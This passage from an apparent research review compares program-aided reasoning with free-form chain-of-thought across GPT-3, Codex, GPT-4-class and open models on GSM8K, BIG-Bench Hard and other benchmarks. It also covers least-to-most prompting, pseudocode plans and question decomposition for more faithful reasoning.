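*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang et al., 2024) shows how badly pure programs do on tasks that are hard to express in code. It tests a hybrid method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that language models had done poorly on. The model writes a program, Python runs every line it can, and the model supplies the results of the rest. For example, a program that counts the fruit in a shopping list may call an undefined function, `is_fruit`, and the model fills in "true" for a peach and "false" for a violin. The hybrid is therefore not faithful by construction, since parts of the calculation come from the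 model.

They also ran a version with Python alone, in which a program that crashes counts as a wrong answer. This is the version that matches program-aided reasoning. The model was `text-davinci-003`:

| BIG-Bench Hard tasks | Free-form | Python alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 71% | 80% | 95% |
| 12 language tasks | 74% | 18% | 74% |
| All 23 | 72% | 48% | 84% |

Over the whole collection, programs scored 24 points lower than free-form reasoning. Python alone scored zero on nine of the language tasks, which include spotting sarcasm and recommending films. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is a harsh test for a method not designed for such tasks.

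In five tasks, such as sorting words, one program works for every question and only the inputs change. Python alone averaged 100% on these, against 61% for free-form reasoning. Six other tasks also run in Python but need a new program for each question, and the two methods tied at 84% on them. Programs did better on Object Counting but much worse on dates (59% against 84%) and Colored Objects (64% against 87%), although with Codex they had scored higher than free-form reasoning on both.

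The prompts may explain part of that reversal, because they encourage programs with undefined functions. But the hybrid, which fills in those functions, also scored below free-form reasoning on both tasks. `text-davinci-003` was much better at reasoning about dates in prose than Codex had been.

### Three versions of one model

The comparison that gives the clearest view of coding ability is on GSM8K, where Gao and colleagues ran both methods on three successive versions of GPT-3:

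| Model | Free-form | Program-aided | Program advantage | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `text-davinci-001` | 26.5% | 8.6% | −17.9 | None |
| `text-davinci-002` | 46.9% | 65.8% | +18.9 | 36% |
| `text-davinci-003` | 65.3% | 69.8% | +4.5 | 13% |

The oldest model solved a quarter of the problems in prose but wrote a correct program for fewer than one in eleven. An interpreter doesn't help a model that so rarely writes correct programs. On at least 17.9% of the problems, the model found the answer in prose but failed to write a correct program.

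Accuracy rose by 57 points with programs and 20 with prose in `text-davinci-002` compared with the previous version, which turned a large deficit for programs into a large advantage. From `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003`, accuracy rose by 4 points with programs and 18 with prose, and most of the advantage disappeared. The share of errors removed also fell, so the advantage did not shrink just because there were fewer points left to gain.

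The fall appears less steep in other measurements. Chen and colleagues found an advantage of 13.5 points for `text-davinci-002`, and Li and colleagues found 8 for `text-davinci-003`. The program advantage grew with capability at first, but on easy arithmetic it had started to shrink before GPT-4 came out.

The Codex models showed no such reversal. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on `code-cushman-001`, `code-davinci-001` and `code-davinci-002`, and found that programs improved accuracy by a similar proportion on all three. On `code-davinci-002`, the gain was about a tenth of the free-form score. A steady proportion means a larger gain in points for a better model, since a tenth of 20% is 2 points and a tenth of 65% is 6.5. All three models were specialized in code, so none had the weak coding ability of `text-davinci-001`.

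Gao and colleagues conclude that programs help once a model's "code modeling ability" is high enough. This is plausible, but they report no separate coding score for the three GPT-3 versions, so the evidence that `text-davinci-001` was weak at coding is mainly that its programs failed.

### Small models that gained from code

One result seems to contradict the idea of a threshold. Li and colleagues ran their hybrid on three small, early GPT-3 models (`text-ada-001`, `text-babbage-001` and `text-curie-001`) and on `text-davinci-003`. The hybrid improved on direct answers for all four models, while chain-of-thought did so only for the largest. They suggest that structured code is easier for a small model to write than reasoning in prose.

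The small model's results may reflect copying rather than coding ability. In the five tasks where one program fits every question, the worked examples already contain that program, so the model only has to copy it and change the inputs. This doesn't work on GSM8K, where `text-davinci-001`, a larger model of the same generation, did very poorly with programs.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues fits the copying explanation. They replaced the worked examples with examples from unrelated tasks, so that there was nothing to copy. The hybrid's lead over chain-of-thought fell from 12 points to 6 for `text-davinci-003`, and from 17 points to zero for a version of Google's PaLM 2 tuned on code. They did not publish a breakdown that would show whether copying explains the results for the smallest models. Their largest model is also from a later generation, so the curve does not isolate the effect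 of size.

### Code training or size

If programs help only a model that can write them, the pattern might have nothing to do with scale. OpenAI may have started training its models on code between `text-davinci-001` and `-002`, and that alone may have produced the jump. *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024) supports the first point, describing `text-davinci-001` as a model without code training. It also notes that `code-davinci-002` was far better at chain-of-thought mathematics. This complicates the explanation because it suggests that code training may also help reasoning in prose, though the survey calls that benefit debatable.

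Model size alone was not enough to make program-aided reasoning more accurate than free-form reasoning. Gao and colleagues mention that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did worse on GSM8K when Google's researchers had it write Python than when it used ordinary chain-of-thought. Codex, with a reported 175 billion parameters, did better with programs.

Training on code was not enough either. Chen and colleagues tried three open code models with 16 billion parameters, two versions of CodeGen and one of CodeT5+, and the programs these models wrote solved only 8% to 13% of GSM8K. They guess that the models were too small and had seen too little data.

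These comparisons all mix up several differences between models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a family of mathematical models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains an experiment that holds size fixed. The researchers took one model with 1.3 billion parameters and continued its training in different ways, with 400 billion tokens of general text or code, 150 billion tokens of mathematics, or a combination. They then tested each result with chain-of-thought and with programs:

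| Further training | GSM8K, free-form | GSM8K, programs | Advantage on GSM8K | Advantage on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 2.7% | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| General text | 2.9% | 3.3% | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Code | 5.9% | 12.4% | +6.5 | +6.4 |
| General text, then math | 19.1% | 14.3% | −4.8 | −7.7 |
| Code, then math | 21.9% | 17.4% | −4.5 | −5.9 |
| Code and math mixed | 17.6% | 19.7% | +2.1 | +1.4 |

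(MATH is a set of competition problems, much harder than GSM8K.)

Training on code gave program-aided reasoning an advantage over free-form reasoning without any increase in model size, while training on the same amount of general text did not. The rival explanation is therefore right on this point. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives some further support. It reports that removing code from one model's pretraining data cut its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 48.8% to 25.0%. Such a model would be unlikely to reason well in programs.

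In the later rows of the table, the advantage of programs over free-form reasoning varied with which of the two skills the training had favored. Training on mathematics after code made the advantage negative again. The accuracy of the model's programs on GSM8K rose from 12.4% to 17.4%, but its free-form reasoning improved much more. Mixing code and mathematics kept programs ahead on both benchmarks, but left free-form reasoning weaker than any other training that included mathematics did.

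All of these scores are below 22%, so the experiment is better evidence about how an advantage appears than about what happens to strong models. It does suggest one interpretation of the GPT-3 sequence, in which `text-davinci-002` became good at coding while its prose reasoning was still poor, and prose reasoning then caught up in `text-davinci-003`. OpenAI changed too much between versions to tell how much of either improvement came from training on code, mathematics or anything else.

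Specializing in code also doesn't guarantee better programs for word problems. In the same report, the 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, Meta's model for code, solved 27.1% of GSM8K problems with programs, while Mistral, a general model of the same size, solved 48.5%. To write `money_left = money_initial - money_spent`, a model has to know some Python and understand that Olivia spent the money.

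## Smaller gains on easy arithmetic, lasting gains on heavy computation: GPT-4-class models

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, ran chain-of-thought and PAL on the same eight datasets with Codex, ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. No other comparison from this period comes as close to a controlled series, although the prompts may differ a little between models. Each cell gives free-form accuracy, then program-aided accuracy, then the program advantage:

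| Dataset | Codex | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.4 / 71.5 (+7.1) | 80.8 / 79.2 (−1.6) | 94.6 / 94.0 (−0.6) |
| SVAMP | 77.6 / 79.6 (+2.0) | 83.0 / 80.3 (−2.7) | 91.9 / 92.2 (+0.3) |
| ASDIV | 80.2 / 79.1 (−1.1) | 89.3 / 83.0 (−6.3) | 92.7 / 90.2 (−2.5) |
| SingleOP | 92.7 / 95.4 (+2.7) | 94.8 / 90.7 (−4.1) | 97.2 / 95.2 (−2.0) |
| SingleEQ | 93.5 / 96.5 (+3.0) | 97.4 / 97.6 (+0.2) | 97.2 / 98.8 (+1.6) |
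| AddSub | 88.4 / 91.9 (+3.5) | 90.4 / 89.4 (−1.0) | 93.9 / 94.9 (+1.0) |
| MultiArith | 95.7 / 99.7 (+4.0) | 98.7 / 96.3 (−2.4) | 98.0 / 98.5 (+0.5) |
| Date Understanding | 64.5 / 77.5 (+13.0) | 69.1 / 68.3 (−0.8) | 90.0 / 88.1 (−1.9) |

The first seven datasets are arithmetic word problems. With Codex, programs were more accurate than free-form reasoning on seven of the eight datasets, by 4.3 points on average over all eight. With ChatGPT, they were less accurate on seven, by 2.3 points on average. With GPT-4, each method was more accurate on four datasets, and programs were 0.5 points less accurate on average.

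The program-aided advantage therefore became a deficit between Codex and ChatGPT, before GPT-4. Better free-form reasoning explains only part of this change. ChatGPT's free-form reasoning was more accurate than Codex's on all eight datasets, but its programs were also less accurate than Codex's on four of them. Codex, unlike ChatGPT, was specialized for code. From ChatGPT to GPT-4, program-aided accuracy rose slightly more than free-form accuracy, which nearly closed the deficit.

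Zhao and colleagues also tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 600 GSM8K problems. The model with 7 billion parameters solved 15.0% in prose and 13.7% with programs, and the one with 13 billion solved 29.0% in prose and 33.3% with programs. The advantage of programs rose from −1.3 to +4.3 percentage points, which looks like the early part of the GPT-3 sequence, when models were just becoming able to write useful programs. However, the smaller model's deficit amounts to only about eight problems.

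Majority voting widened free-form reasoning's lead over program-aided reasoning for ChatGPT. With 15 attempts per problem, free-form accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.8% to 87.4%, but program-aided accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 82.4%, apparently because ChatGPT's programs repeated the same misinterpretation of a problem across attempts. For GPT-4, the two methods were still within half a percentage point of each other after 15 attempts.

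### Choosing between two answers

Equal accuracy does not mean that the two methods solve the same problems. Zhao and colleagues tried to exploit the difference by having a model solve each problem both ways. If the answers agree, the system returns that answer. If not, the model sees the question, the prose solution with its answer, and the program without its output, and picks one with a short explanation. (Llama 2 also saw the program's output.) The accuracy of this system is

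> (share of problems both methods get right) + (share only one gets right) × (rate of correct choices)

On GSM8K, GPT-4 solved 91.5% of problems with both free-form and program-aided reasoning, and another 5.6% with only one of the two. It chose the correct answer on 72.6% of that second group, whereas always choosing the free-form answer would have been correct on 55%. This brought its overall accuracy to 95.6%, one percentage point above free-form reasoning alone. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version, in which each method has some probability of solving each problem, and conclude that combining methods helps only if they differ enough.

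They also report the accuracy of a perfect chooser. Together with the two methods' accuracies, this is enough to work out how often each method was right alone:

| GSM8K | Only the program right | Only the prose right | Both wrong | Perfect chooser | Actual chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17.1% | 10.0% | 18.5% | 81.5% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.6% | 89.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 97.1% | 95.6% |

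The program advantage is the first column minus the second. When free-form reasoning failed, the program was right 48% of the time with Codex, 45% with ChatGPT and 46% with GPT-4, so this rate changed little from 2022 to 2023. But when the program failed, free-form reasoning was right more often with the newer models, rising from 35% of the time with Codex to 49% with ChatGPT and 52% with GPT-4.

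Some of this coverage is luck, because any second attempt will fix some errors. When Zhao and colleagues paired ChatGPT's prose solution with a second one, sampled with slightly more randomness, the second was right on 39% of the problems the first got wrong, not far below the 45% for programs. But choosing between two prose solutions brought no gain, while choosing between prose and a program brought a gain of 1.8 points. Mistakes seem easier to spot when the two solutions are of different kinds.

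Zhao and colleagues read 100 GSM8K problems on which ChatGPT gave different answers when it wrote a program and when it reasoned in prose. Each method was correct on half of them. ChatGPT was better at calculating and keeping track of how quantities relate when it wrote programs, and better at understanding the wording and working backward from a known result when it reasoned in prose.

The gains from choosing between the two solutions depend on their order, since the models tended to pick whichever came first. Codex reached 74.7% when the program came first but 69.9% when the prose did, which is below the accuracy of programs alone. The main results use the better order for each model. Order mattered less for GPT-4, which gained 1.0 or 0.5 points depending on which solution came first.

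### Plans run by Python and plans worked through in text

School arithmetic asks little of an interpreter. *To CoT or not to CoT?* tests what happens when the calculations get harder. Besides free-form reasoning, it has a model write a Python program as a plan and then work through it step by step in text, or hands the program to Python. The benchmarks include GSM8K and GSM-Hard, the version of GSM8K with large numbers:

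| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, free-form | 56.2% | 86.4% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| GSM8K, plan worked through in text | 45.0% | 78.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K, plan run by Python | 59.8% | 80.3% | 94.4% | 90.5% |
| GSM-Hard, free-form | 20.3% | 32.4% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| GSM-Hard, plan worked through in text | 18.7% | 32.4% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
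| GSM-Hard, plan run by Python | 44.2% | 57.9% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

On GSM8K, programs were more accurate than free-form reasoning only for Mistral 7B, the weakest of the four models. On GSM-Hard, they were more accurate for all four, by 18 to 26 points. Writing a program as a plan helped little by itself. GPT-4o mini solved 39.3% of GSM8K when it had to state the answer immediately after its program, compared with 32.8% when it answered with no plan.

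The paper used the PAL prompt for the programs that Python ran and a different prompt for the plans that models worked through in text. The difference in prompts could explain a gap of a few points, but is unlikely to explain one of 18 points or more.

The models' programs scored 16 to 26 points lower on GSM-Hard than on GSM8K, although Python handles large numbers as easily as small ones. The unrealistic quantities may have kept the models from writing correct programs, or the programs may have been correct but disagreed with the official answers, which came from Codex's programs. Codex lost only 11 points, which fits the second explanation. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 42 points with free-form reasoning and by 20 with programs, so large-number arithmetic may account for only about half of the free-form drop.

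The paper also covers logic, where the plan is a set of logical formulas and a theorem prover solves them. On the easier deductive problems in ContextHub, which states logical rules in everyday language, the prover beat free-form reasoning by 11 to 32 points. On FOLIO, a harder set that Logic-LM also translates, the prover did worse than free-form reasoning for all four models, by 2 to 8 points. Between 17% and 47% of the FOLIO plans didn't run, and the system answered those problems at random.

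*To CoT or not to CoT?* concludes that chain-of-thought is a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. Its results support this for GSM-Hard and most of ContextHub, but not for GSM8K, where chain-of-thought did slightly better than the solver for three of the four models.

### Tasks that prose could not carry out

GPT-4 showed much larger program advantages on tasks that need an exact procedure. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning*, compared chain-of-thought with program-of-thought on six of them. Both methods got two general worked examples, with the reasoning in prose for one and in code for the other:

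| Task | GPT-3.5, program advantage | GPT-4, free-form | GPT-4, programs | GPT-4, program advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese remainder theorem (find a number from its remainders) | +72.4 | 0.0% | 84.4% | +84.4 |
| Dyck language (close a sequence of brackets) | −34.0 | 39.6% | 66.4% | +26.8 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | +37.2 | 81.2% | 98.4% | +17.2 |
| Word sorting | +24.8 | 84.4% | 99.6% | +15.2 |
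| GSM-Hard | +9.4 | 54.9% | 69.3% | +14.4 |
| Scheduling a meeting | +9.6 | 82.8% | 85.2% | +2.4 |

The average advantage of program-aided reasoning grew from 19.9 points with GPT-3.5 to 26.7 with GPT-4. Most of that increase came from the bracket task, where GPT-3.5's programs solved only 4% of problems. GPT-4 could write a usable program for the task, but its accuracy when reasoning in prose barely improved, so better coding made the interpreter more useful.

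Part of the advantage of programs over prose reasoning depended on the examples. When GPT-4 got worked examples written for the specific task, it solved every shuffled-objects problem in prose, so programs no longer had an advantage there. On GSM-Hard, programs still led by 16.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also let the models write up to three more programs on some tasks when the first one crashed.

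Their own format, in which the model first sets out the relevant facts as data and then writes a function to process them, raised GPT-4's accuracy to 91.6% on brackets and 97.2% on remainders. It didn't help on GSM-Hard. It failed only once on word sorting, when GPT-4 copied "steelmake" into the program as "steelmaker". The program correctly sorted the list it was given, so the only error was in translating the problem into code.

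### Telling a model to use code

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, looked at a wider range of problems. They chose 14 tasks that a program can solve in principle, covering mathematics, logic puzzles, robot planning and counting letters, with more than 300 trials of each. In one condition they added a sentence telling the model to answer with text, and in another a sentence telling it to answer with code. A program that ran for more than 30 seconds counted as a failure. These are ten of the tasks, with text accuracy, code accuracy and the difference:

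| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large numbers | 15 / 100 (+85) | 26 / 100 (+74) | 38 / 100 (+62) |
| Counting letters in a word | 44 / 100 (+56) | 78 / 100 (+22) | 71 / 100 (+29) |
| Planning a robot's path | 8 / 36 (+28) | 21 / 58 (+37) | 44 / 71 (+27) |
| GSM-Hard | 56 / 67 (+11) | 72 / 77 (+5) | 80 / 82 (+2) |
| MATH, counting and probability | 58 / 71 (+13) | 92 / 78 (−14) | 87 / 84 (−3) |
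| MATH, geometry | 48 / 52 (+4) | 72 / 72 (0) | 73 / 68 (−5) |
| Logical deduction | 38 / 38 (0) | 80 / 67 (−13) | 91 / 79 (−12) |
| Date Understanding | 53 / 50 (−3) | 85 / 57 (−28) | 88 / 64 (−24) |
| BoxLift (assigning robots to lift boxes) | 25 / 21 (−4) | 42 / 41 (−1) | 57 / 30 (−27) |
| Game of 24 | 4 / 12 (+8) | 16 / 9 (−7) | 23 / 5 (−18) |

Code helped GPT-4o on only five of the 14 tasks. On GSM-Hard and the two MATH subjects, code gave GPT-3.5 a small or moderate advantage that shrank or reversed with GPT-4o, but on multiplication code's advantage with GPT-4o was still 62 points.

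The GSM-Hard figures conflict with those in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. GPT-4o mini had a program advantage of 18 points there and 5 points here, mostly because its free-form reasoning scored 52% there and 72% here. Different prompts, samples or grading could be responsible. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues used GPT-4o to help put answers into a standard format, which may have kept some correct answers from being marked wrong. The size of the advantage on GSM-Hard is therefore quite uncertain, even for a single model.

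They give three reasons why code sometimes did worse. The first is that some programs are hard to write. A program for BoxLift has to check which robots can lift which boxes, find a short schedule and simulate it, and a mistake in any part ruins the result. In one case GPT-4o's program went into an infinite loop, while its text answer was partly right.

The second is that models have less room to think when they write code. One date question says that Jane quit her job on March 20, 2020, and that 176 days have passed since then, and asks for the date one year before today. GPT-4o answered correctly when it reasoned in prose, but the program it wrote ignored the 176 days.

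The third is that some programs only restate free-form reasoning as code. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine a few given numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. A useful program searches through the combinations, but the models often wrote programs that only calculated and checked a few preselected ones, so the interpreter added almost nothing.

Letting the model reason in text before it wrote the program removed much of the deficit. GPT-4o's programs then beat its text answers on nine tasks instead of five, though some of the margins were only about a point. Its program score rose from 30% to 68% on BoxLift and from 84% to 88% on counting and probability. On dates it rose from 64% to 72%, still well below the 88% for text. The scores GPT-4o got when simply told to use code therefore understate what it could do with programs, but part of the deficit remained even when it reasoned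 first.

Another way to get the benefit of both methods was to give a model its text answer, its program and the program's output, and ask for a final answer. This was more accurate than text alone or code alone for four of the six models in the study. Like Zhao and colleagues' chooser, it loses the guarantee that the answer comes from the program.

### GPT-3.5 ahead of GPT-4o

The oddest results came from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, with which models could choose whether to use code. On the Game of 24, GPT-3.5 solved 92% of the puzzles with it, GPT-4o mini 62%, and GPT-4o 18%.

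GPT-4o never used the interpreter on these puzzles. The other two models used it every time, but GPT-4o mini more often wrote programs that only checked its own guesses. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues attribute the pattern to overconfidence, meaning that the more capable models rely on text even where code would work better. This reasonably describes what the models did, but the study did not measure confidence separately.

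Multiplication shows the same pattern more clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini used code and got everything right, while GPT-4o got 84% right. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and very large ones correctly with code. Nearly all its errors came in between, where it still tried to multiply in text. It wrote code for 77% of the problems and got all of those right, but it got fewer than a third right of the 23% it did in text.

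GPT-4o could program well enough to solve most Game of 24 puzzles, but its score depended on the prompt. With a long set of instructions from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, placed before the question, it wrote code for every puzzle and solved 88%. With a single sentence telling it to use code, it solved 5%. The choice of prompt thus moved GPT-4o's program-aided score from 18 points below its free-form score to 65 points above it. GPT-3.5 did worse with added instructions, solving 92% with the interpreter alone and 6% with the interpreter and instructions.

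Code Interpreter made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy on competition mathematics. On MATH geometry, the model scored 73% both with the tool and when told to use text. On counting and probability, it scored 89% with the tool and 87% with text. When it had the tool, it wrote code for about a quarter of the geometry questions and just over half of the counting and probability questions. On GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues mention a concurrent system in which GPT-4 used Code Interpreter to check its own answers and reached 97%. Their own chooser reached 96.8% with voting over 15 samples.

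### Ceilings, memory and fewer slips

The advantage can shrink because the benchmark no longer has problems that are difficult for the models, because the models have seen the problems before, or because they make fewer execution errors. Only the last would make interpreters less useful on new problems.

A ceiling effect can explain only part of the change on GSM8K. GPT-4 left just 5.4% of the problems unsolved with free-form reasoning, so programs could not have matched the 7.1-point gain they brought with Codex. But a ceiling alone can't make programs less accurate than free-form reasoning, as they were with GPT-4. They were also less accurate with ChatGPT, which left 19% of the problems unsolved with free-form reasoning. Switching from free-form reasoning to programs reduced the number of errors by 20% with Codex and increased it by 11% with GPT-4, though that increase is only about eight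 problems out of 1,319.

Memorization is harder to rule out. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and both *To CoT or not to CoT?* and Zhang and colleagues used GSM-Hard partly because models might have trained on the original. *To CoT or not to CoT?* argues that a model with memorized answers should do well without any reasoning. GPT-4o solved 58.8% of GSM8K that way and 95.8% with chain-of-thought, so memorized answers can't explain the whole score. The test doesn't detect a model that has memorized solutions and needs to write them out. Since GSM8K's published solutions are in prose, memorizing them would probably help free-form reasoning more than programs and make the program advantage look smaller than it is.

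GSM-Hard doesn't settle this, because its new numbers make a memorized solution less useful but also make the arithmetic harder. Testing with new numbers of the same size as the old ones would separate the two effects.

The best evidence that stronger models make fewer execution slips comes from comparing accuracy when a plan is run in Python with accuracy when the model works through it in text. On GSM8K, Python led by 14.8 points for Mistral 7B and 1.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, but was slightly behind for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. The two stronger models therefore lost almost no points to execution on calculations of this size. On GSM-Hard, Python led by 25.5 points for each of the two weaker models and still by 18 to 19 for the two stronger ones.

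Ceiling effects and memorization are unlikely to distort results on multiplication of large random numbers, because text accuracy is low and there are far too many possible questions to memorize. Text accuracy rose from 15% with GPT-3.5 to 38% with GPT-4o, while code was right every time with both. GPT-4-class models had reduced their execution errors enough to make an interpreter nearly redundant for easy arithmetic word problems, but not for multiplying two long numbers.

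## Structured decomposition without an interpreter

In structured decomposition, the model answers its own sub-questions without an interpreter, so any gain over free-form reasoning has to come from the structure.

### Easy parts first

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2023), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wanted models to solve problems harder than the worked examples in their prompts. Their method has two stages and needs no training:

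1. **Decomposition.** The model sees examples of problems split into simpler ones, and then splits the new problem in the same way.
2. **Solving.** The model answers the first sub-problem. The system adds that answer to the prompt, along with the next sub-problem, and calls the model again. The last sub-problem is the original problem.

A toy task shows how least-to-most prompting differs from chain-of-thought. The model has to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" becomes "keg". A chain-of-thought solution goes through every word and joins all the letters at the end. With least-to-most prompting, the model has already found that "think, machine" gives "ke" and only has to add a "g", so each step is equally small however long the list is.

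Given two worked examples, one with two words and one with three, Codex got 94.0% of four-word lists right with least-to-most prompting and 84.2% with chain-of-thought. On twelve-word lists, the scores were 74.0% and 31.8%, and giving chain-of-thought eight examples raised its score only to 38.4%. Most of the remaining errors with least-to-most prompting were dropped or doubled letters, which are execution errors that one line of Python would avoid. For example, Codex added "w" to "dte" and got "dte".

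### Building up a SCAN command

The best-known result comes from SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In its hardest version, the test sequences are longer than those in the training set. Codex solved 99.7% of these with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought. Both prompts contained the same 14 examples of translated commands, so the difference comes from splitting commands into shorter ones, for which least-to-most prompting used eight more examples. Earlier systems designed for SCAN trained on more than 15,000 examples.

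One of the commands that Codex solved was "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right". In SCAN, "around" means turning and acting four times, and "opposite" means turning twice before acting. Codex split the command and answered the parts in this order:

| Sub-command | Answer |
|---|---|
| jump left | TURN LEFT, JUMP |
| jump around left | (TURN LEFT, JUMP) × 4 |
| jump around left thrice | (TURN LEFT, JUMP) × 4 × 3 |
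| walk opposite right | TURN RIGHT × 2, WALK |
| the whole command | the third answer followed by the fourth |

The order matters because the 14 examples explain "around" and "thrice" separately but never combine them. By the time Codex reached "thrice", it had already translated the "around" phrase and only had to repeat the result. With chain-of-thought, it often translated the whole phrase at once. For "walk and walk around left thrice", it wrote the four repetitions for "around" but omitted "thrice", which gave 4 turns instead of 12.

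When an older model, `code-davinci-001`, split up "run around left twice", it went from "run left" to the full phrase without the intermediate step "run around left", so it repeated the action twice instead of eight times.

Because each sub-command gets its own call, the model also does only one small translation at a time. Each call includes the earlier answers, however, so the calls are not independent.

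The models wrote repetitions in shorthand, such as `"LOOK" * 2`, which a script expanded afterward. The experiment therefore involved some outside computation, but the script did the same for chain-of-thought outputs.

SCAN suits least-to-most prompting unusually well because the grammar of a command shows where to split it. On GSM8K, the method raised Codex's accuracy only from 60.9% with chain-of-thought to 62.4%. It was slightly less accurate than chain-of-thought on two-step problems (74.5% against 76.7%) and more accurate on those with five or more steps (45.2% against 39.1%). Codex evidently broke short word problems into steps without explicit instruction.

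Zhou and colleagues also found that when a person wrote the decomposition, Codex could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. This suggests that the difficulty was in planning, though a good decomposition of a word problem already contains much of the solution. They add that examples of splitting math problems don't teach a model to split common-sense questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so each new kind of problem needs a new prompt.

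### One plan for a whole task

In least-to-most prompting, the model makes a new plan for every problem. *Language Models as Compilers* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced Think-and-Execute, in which the model makes one plan for a whole task. GPT-3.5 reads three questions from the task, analyzes what they have in common, and writes pseudocode, which looks like a program but need not run. A model then works through the pseudocode for each question and writes out what every `print` statement would display.

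One task, Web of Lies, asks whether someone is telling the truth. Suppose Vina is truthful. Helene calls Vina a liar, Kandi says Helene is truthful, Jamey calls Kandi a liar, and Ka calls Jamey a liar, so Ka is lying. In Chae and colleagues' example, both chain-of-thought and a Python program reach the wrong answer. The program contains the line `kandi = vina` instead of `kandi = helene`, a translation error that an interpreter cannot detect. The pseudocode loops through the statements and prints whether each speaker is truthful, and a model that follows it gets the right answer.

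They tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with no worked solutions in the prompt:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 36.9% |
| Free-form reasoning | 48.0% |
| Task-level plan in ordinary language | 37.8% |
| A new Python program for each question, run by an interpreter | 32.4% |
| Task-level pseudocode, followed in text | 60.4% |

Pseudocode improved accuracy over free-form reasoning most on tasks that require tracking changes, such as following shuffled objects (from 37.6% to 65.6%) or a path of moves on a grid (from 73.2% to 96.8%). Accuracy fell by about 5 points on recognizing geometric shapes. On closing sequences of brackets, pseudocode scored 6.0% and free-form reasoning 4.4%, so a better plan helped little when GPT-3.5 could not carry out the task.

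These results seem to conflict with those of Tong and colleagues, who found that code simulated by the model was no more accurate than prose. But their models wrote a new program for each problem, while Think-and-Execute reuses one plan that GPT-3.5 prepared with the help of human-written pseudocode for other tasks. The plan's `print` statements also force the model to write down intermediate results. Removing them lowered accuracy, as did removing comments and meaningful variable names. The plans in ordinary language may have scored 10 points below free-form reasoning because they did not force the model to write down intermediate results in the same way. If so, the gain comes more from having a good plan and being made to write down these results than from the pseudocode format.

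The 32.4% for Python programs also understates how well program-aided reasoning can work, because it includes a score of 0.4% for programs written without examples on a task about people's schedules.

Pseudocode written by GPT-3.5 also helped smaller models. It raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama from 28.2% with free-form reasoning to 36.3%, and that of the 7-billion version from 18.4% to 30.8%. With GPT-4, the method averaged 81.7%, compared with 77.9% for Self-Discover, another planning method. That comparison doesn't show how much either method improved on GPT-4's free-form reasoning.

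### Sub-questions in separate contexts

Researchers also imposed structure for reasons other than accuracy. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared chain-of-thought with two kinds of decomposition to test whether sub-questions make a model's answer depend more on its stated reasoning.

Suppose the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes and answers a sub-question about each band in a single response. In factored decomposition, the model answers each sub-question in a separate call, without the original question or the other sub-questions in its context. One call might contain only "When was the band Paramore formed?" The model can then fill in or revise the remaining sub-questions. In a final call, it receives the original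 question with all the sub-questions and answers, and chooses between the options.

The model shared its base with Claude 1.3, and the test had 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets:

| | Chain-of-thought | Decomposition, one context | Decomposition, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
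| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when every worked example has answer A | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | None |

To plant a mistake, the model made one step of the reasoning wrong, then continued from there. If the final answer stayed the same, the reasoning may have had little influence on it, although a model that corrects the mistake also keeps its answer. For the sensitivity score, Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model already gave its final answer. A higher score means the model needed more of the reasoning to reach that answer.

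Decomposition in one context made answers much more sensitive to planted mistakes, but it also made the model more likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts did best on every measure, because a call that sees only its subquestion can't be swayed by the user's suggestion. Even then, the final call can ignore the sub-answers.

Factored decomposition, which answers each sub-question in a separate context, scored 4.2 points lower than chain-of-thought. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only a third of the accuracy gain from reasoning. Some sub-questions made no sense on their own, and the model sometimes repeated them without fixing the wording.

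### What the next call cannot see

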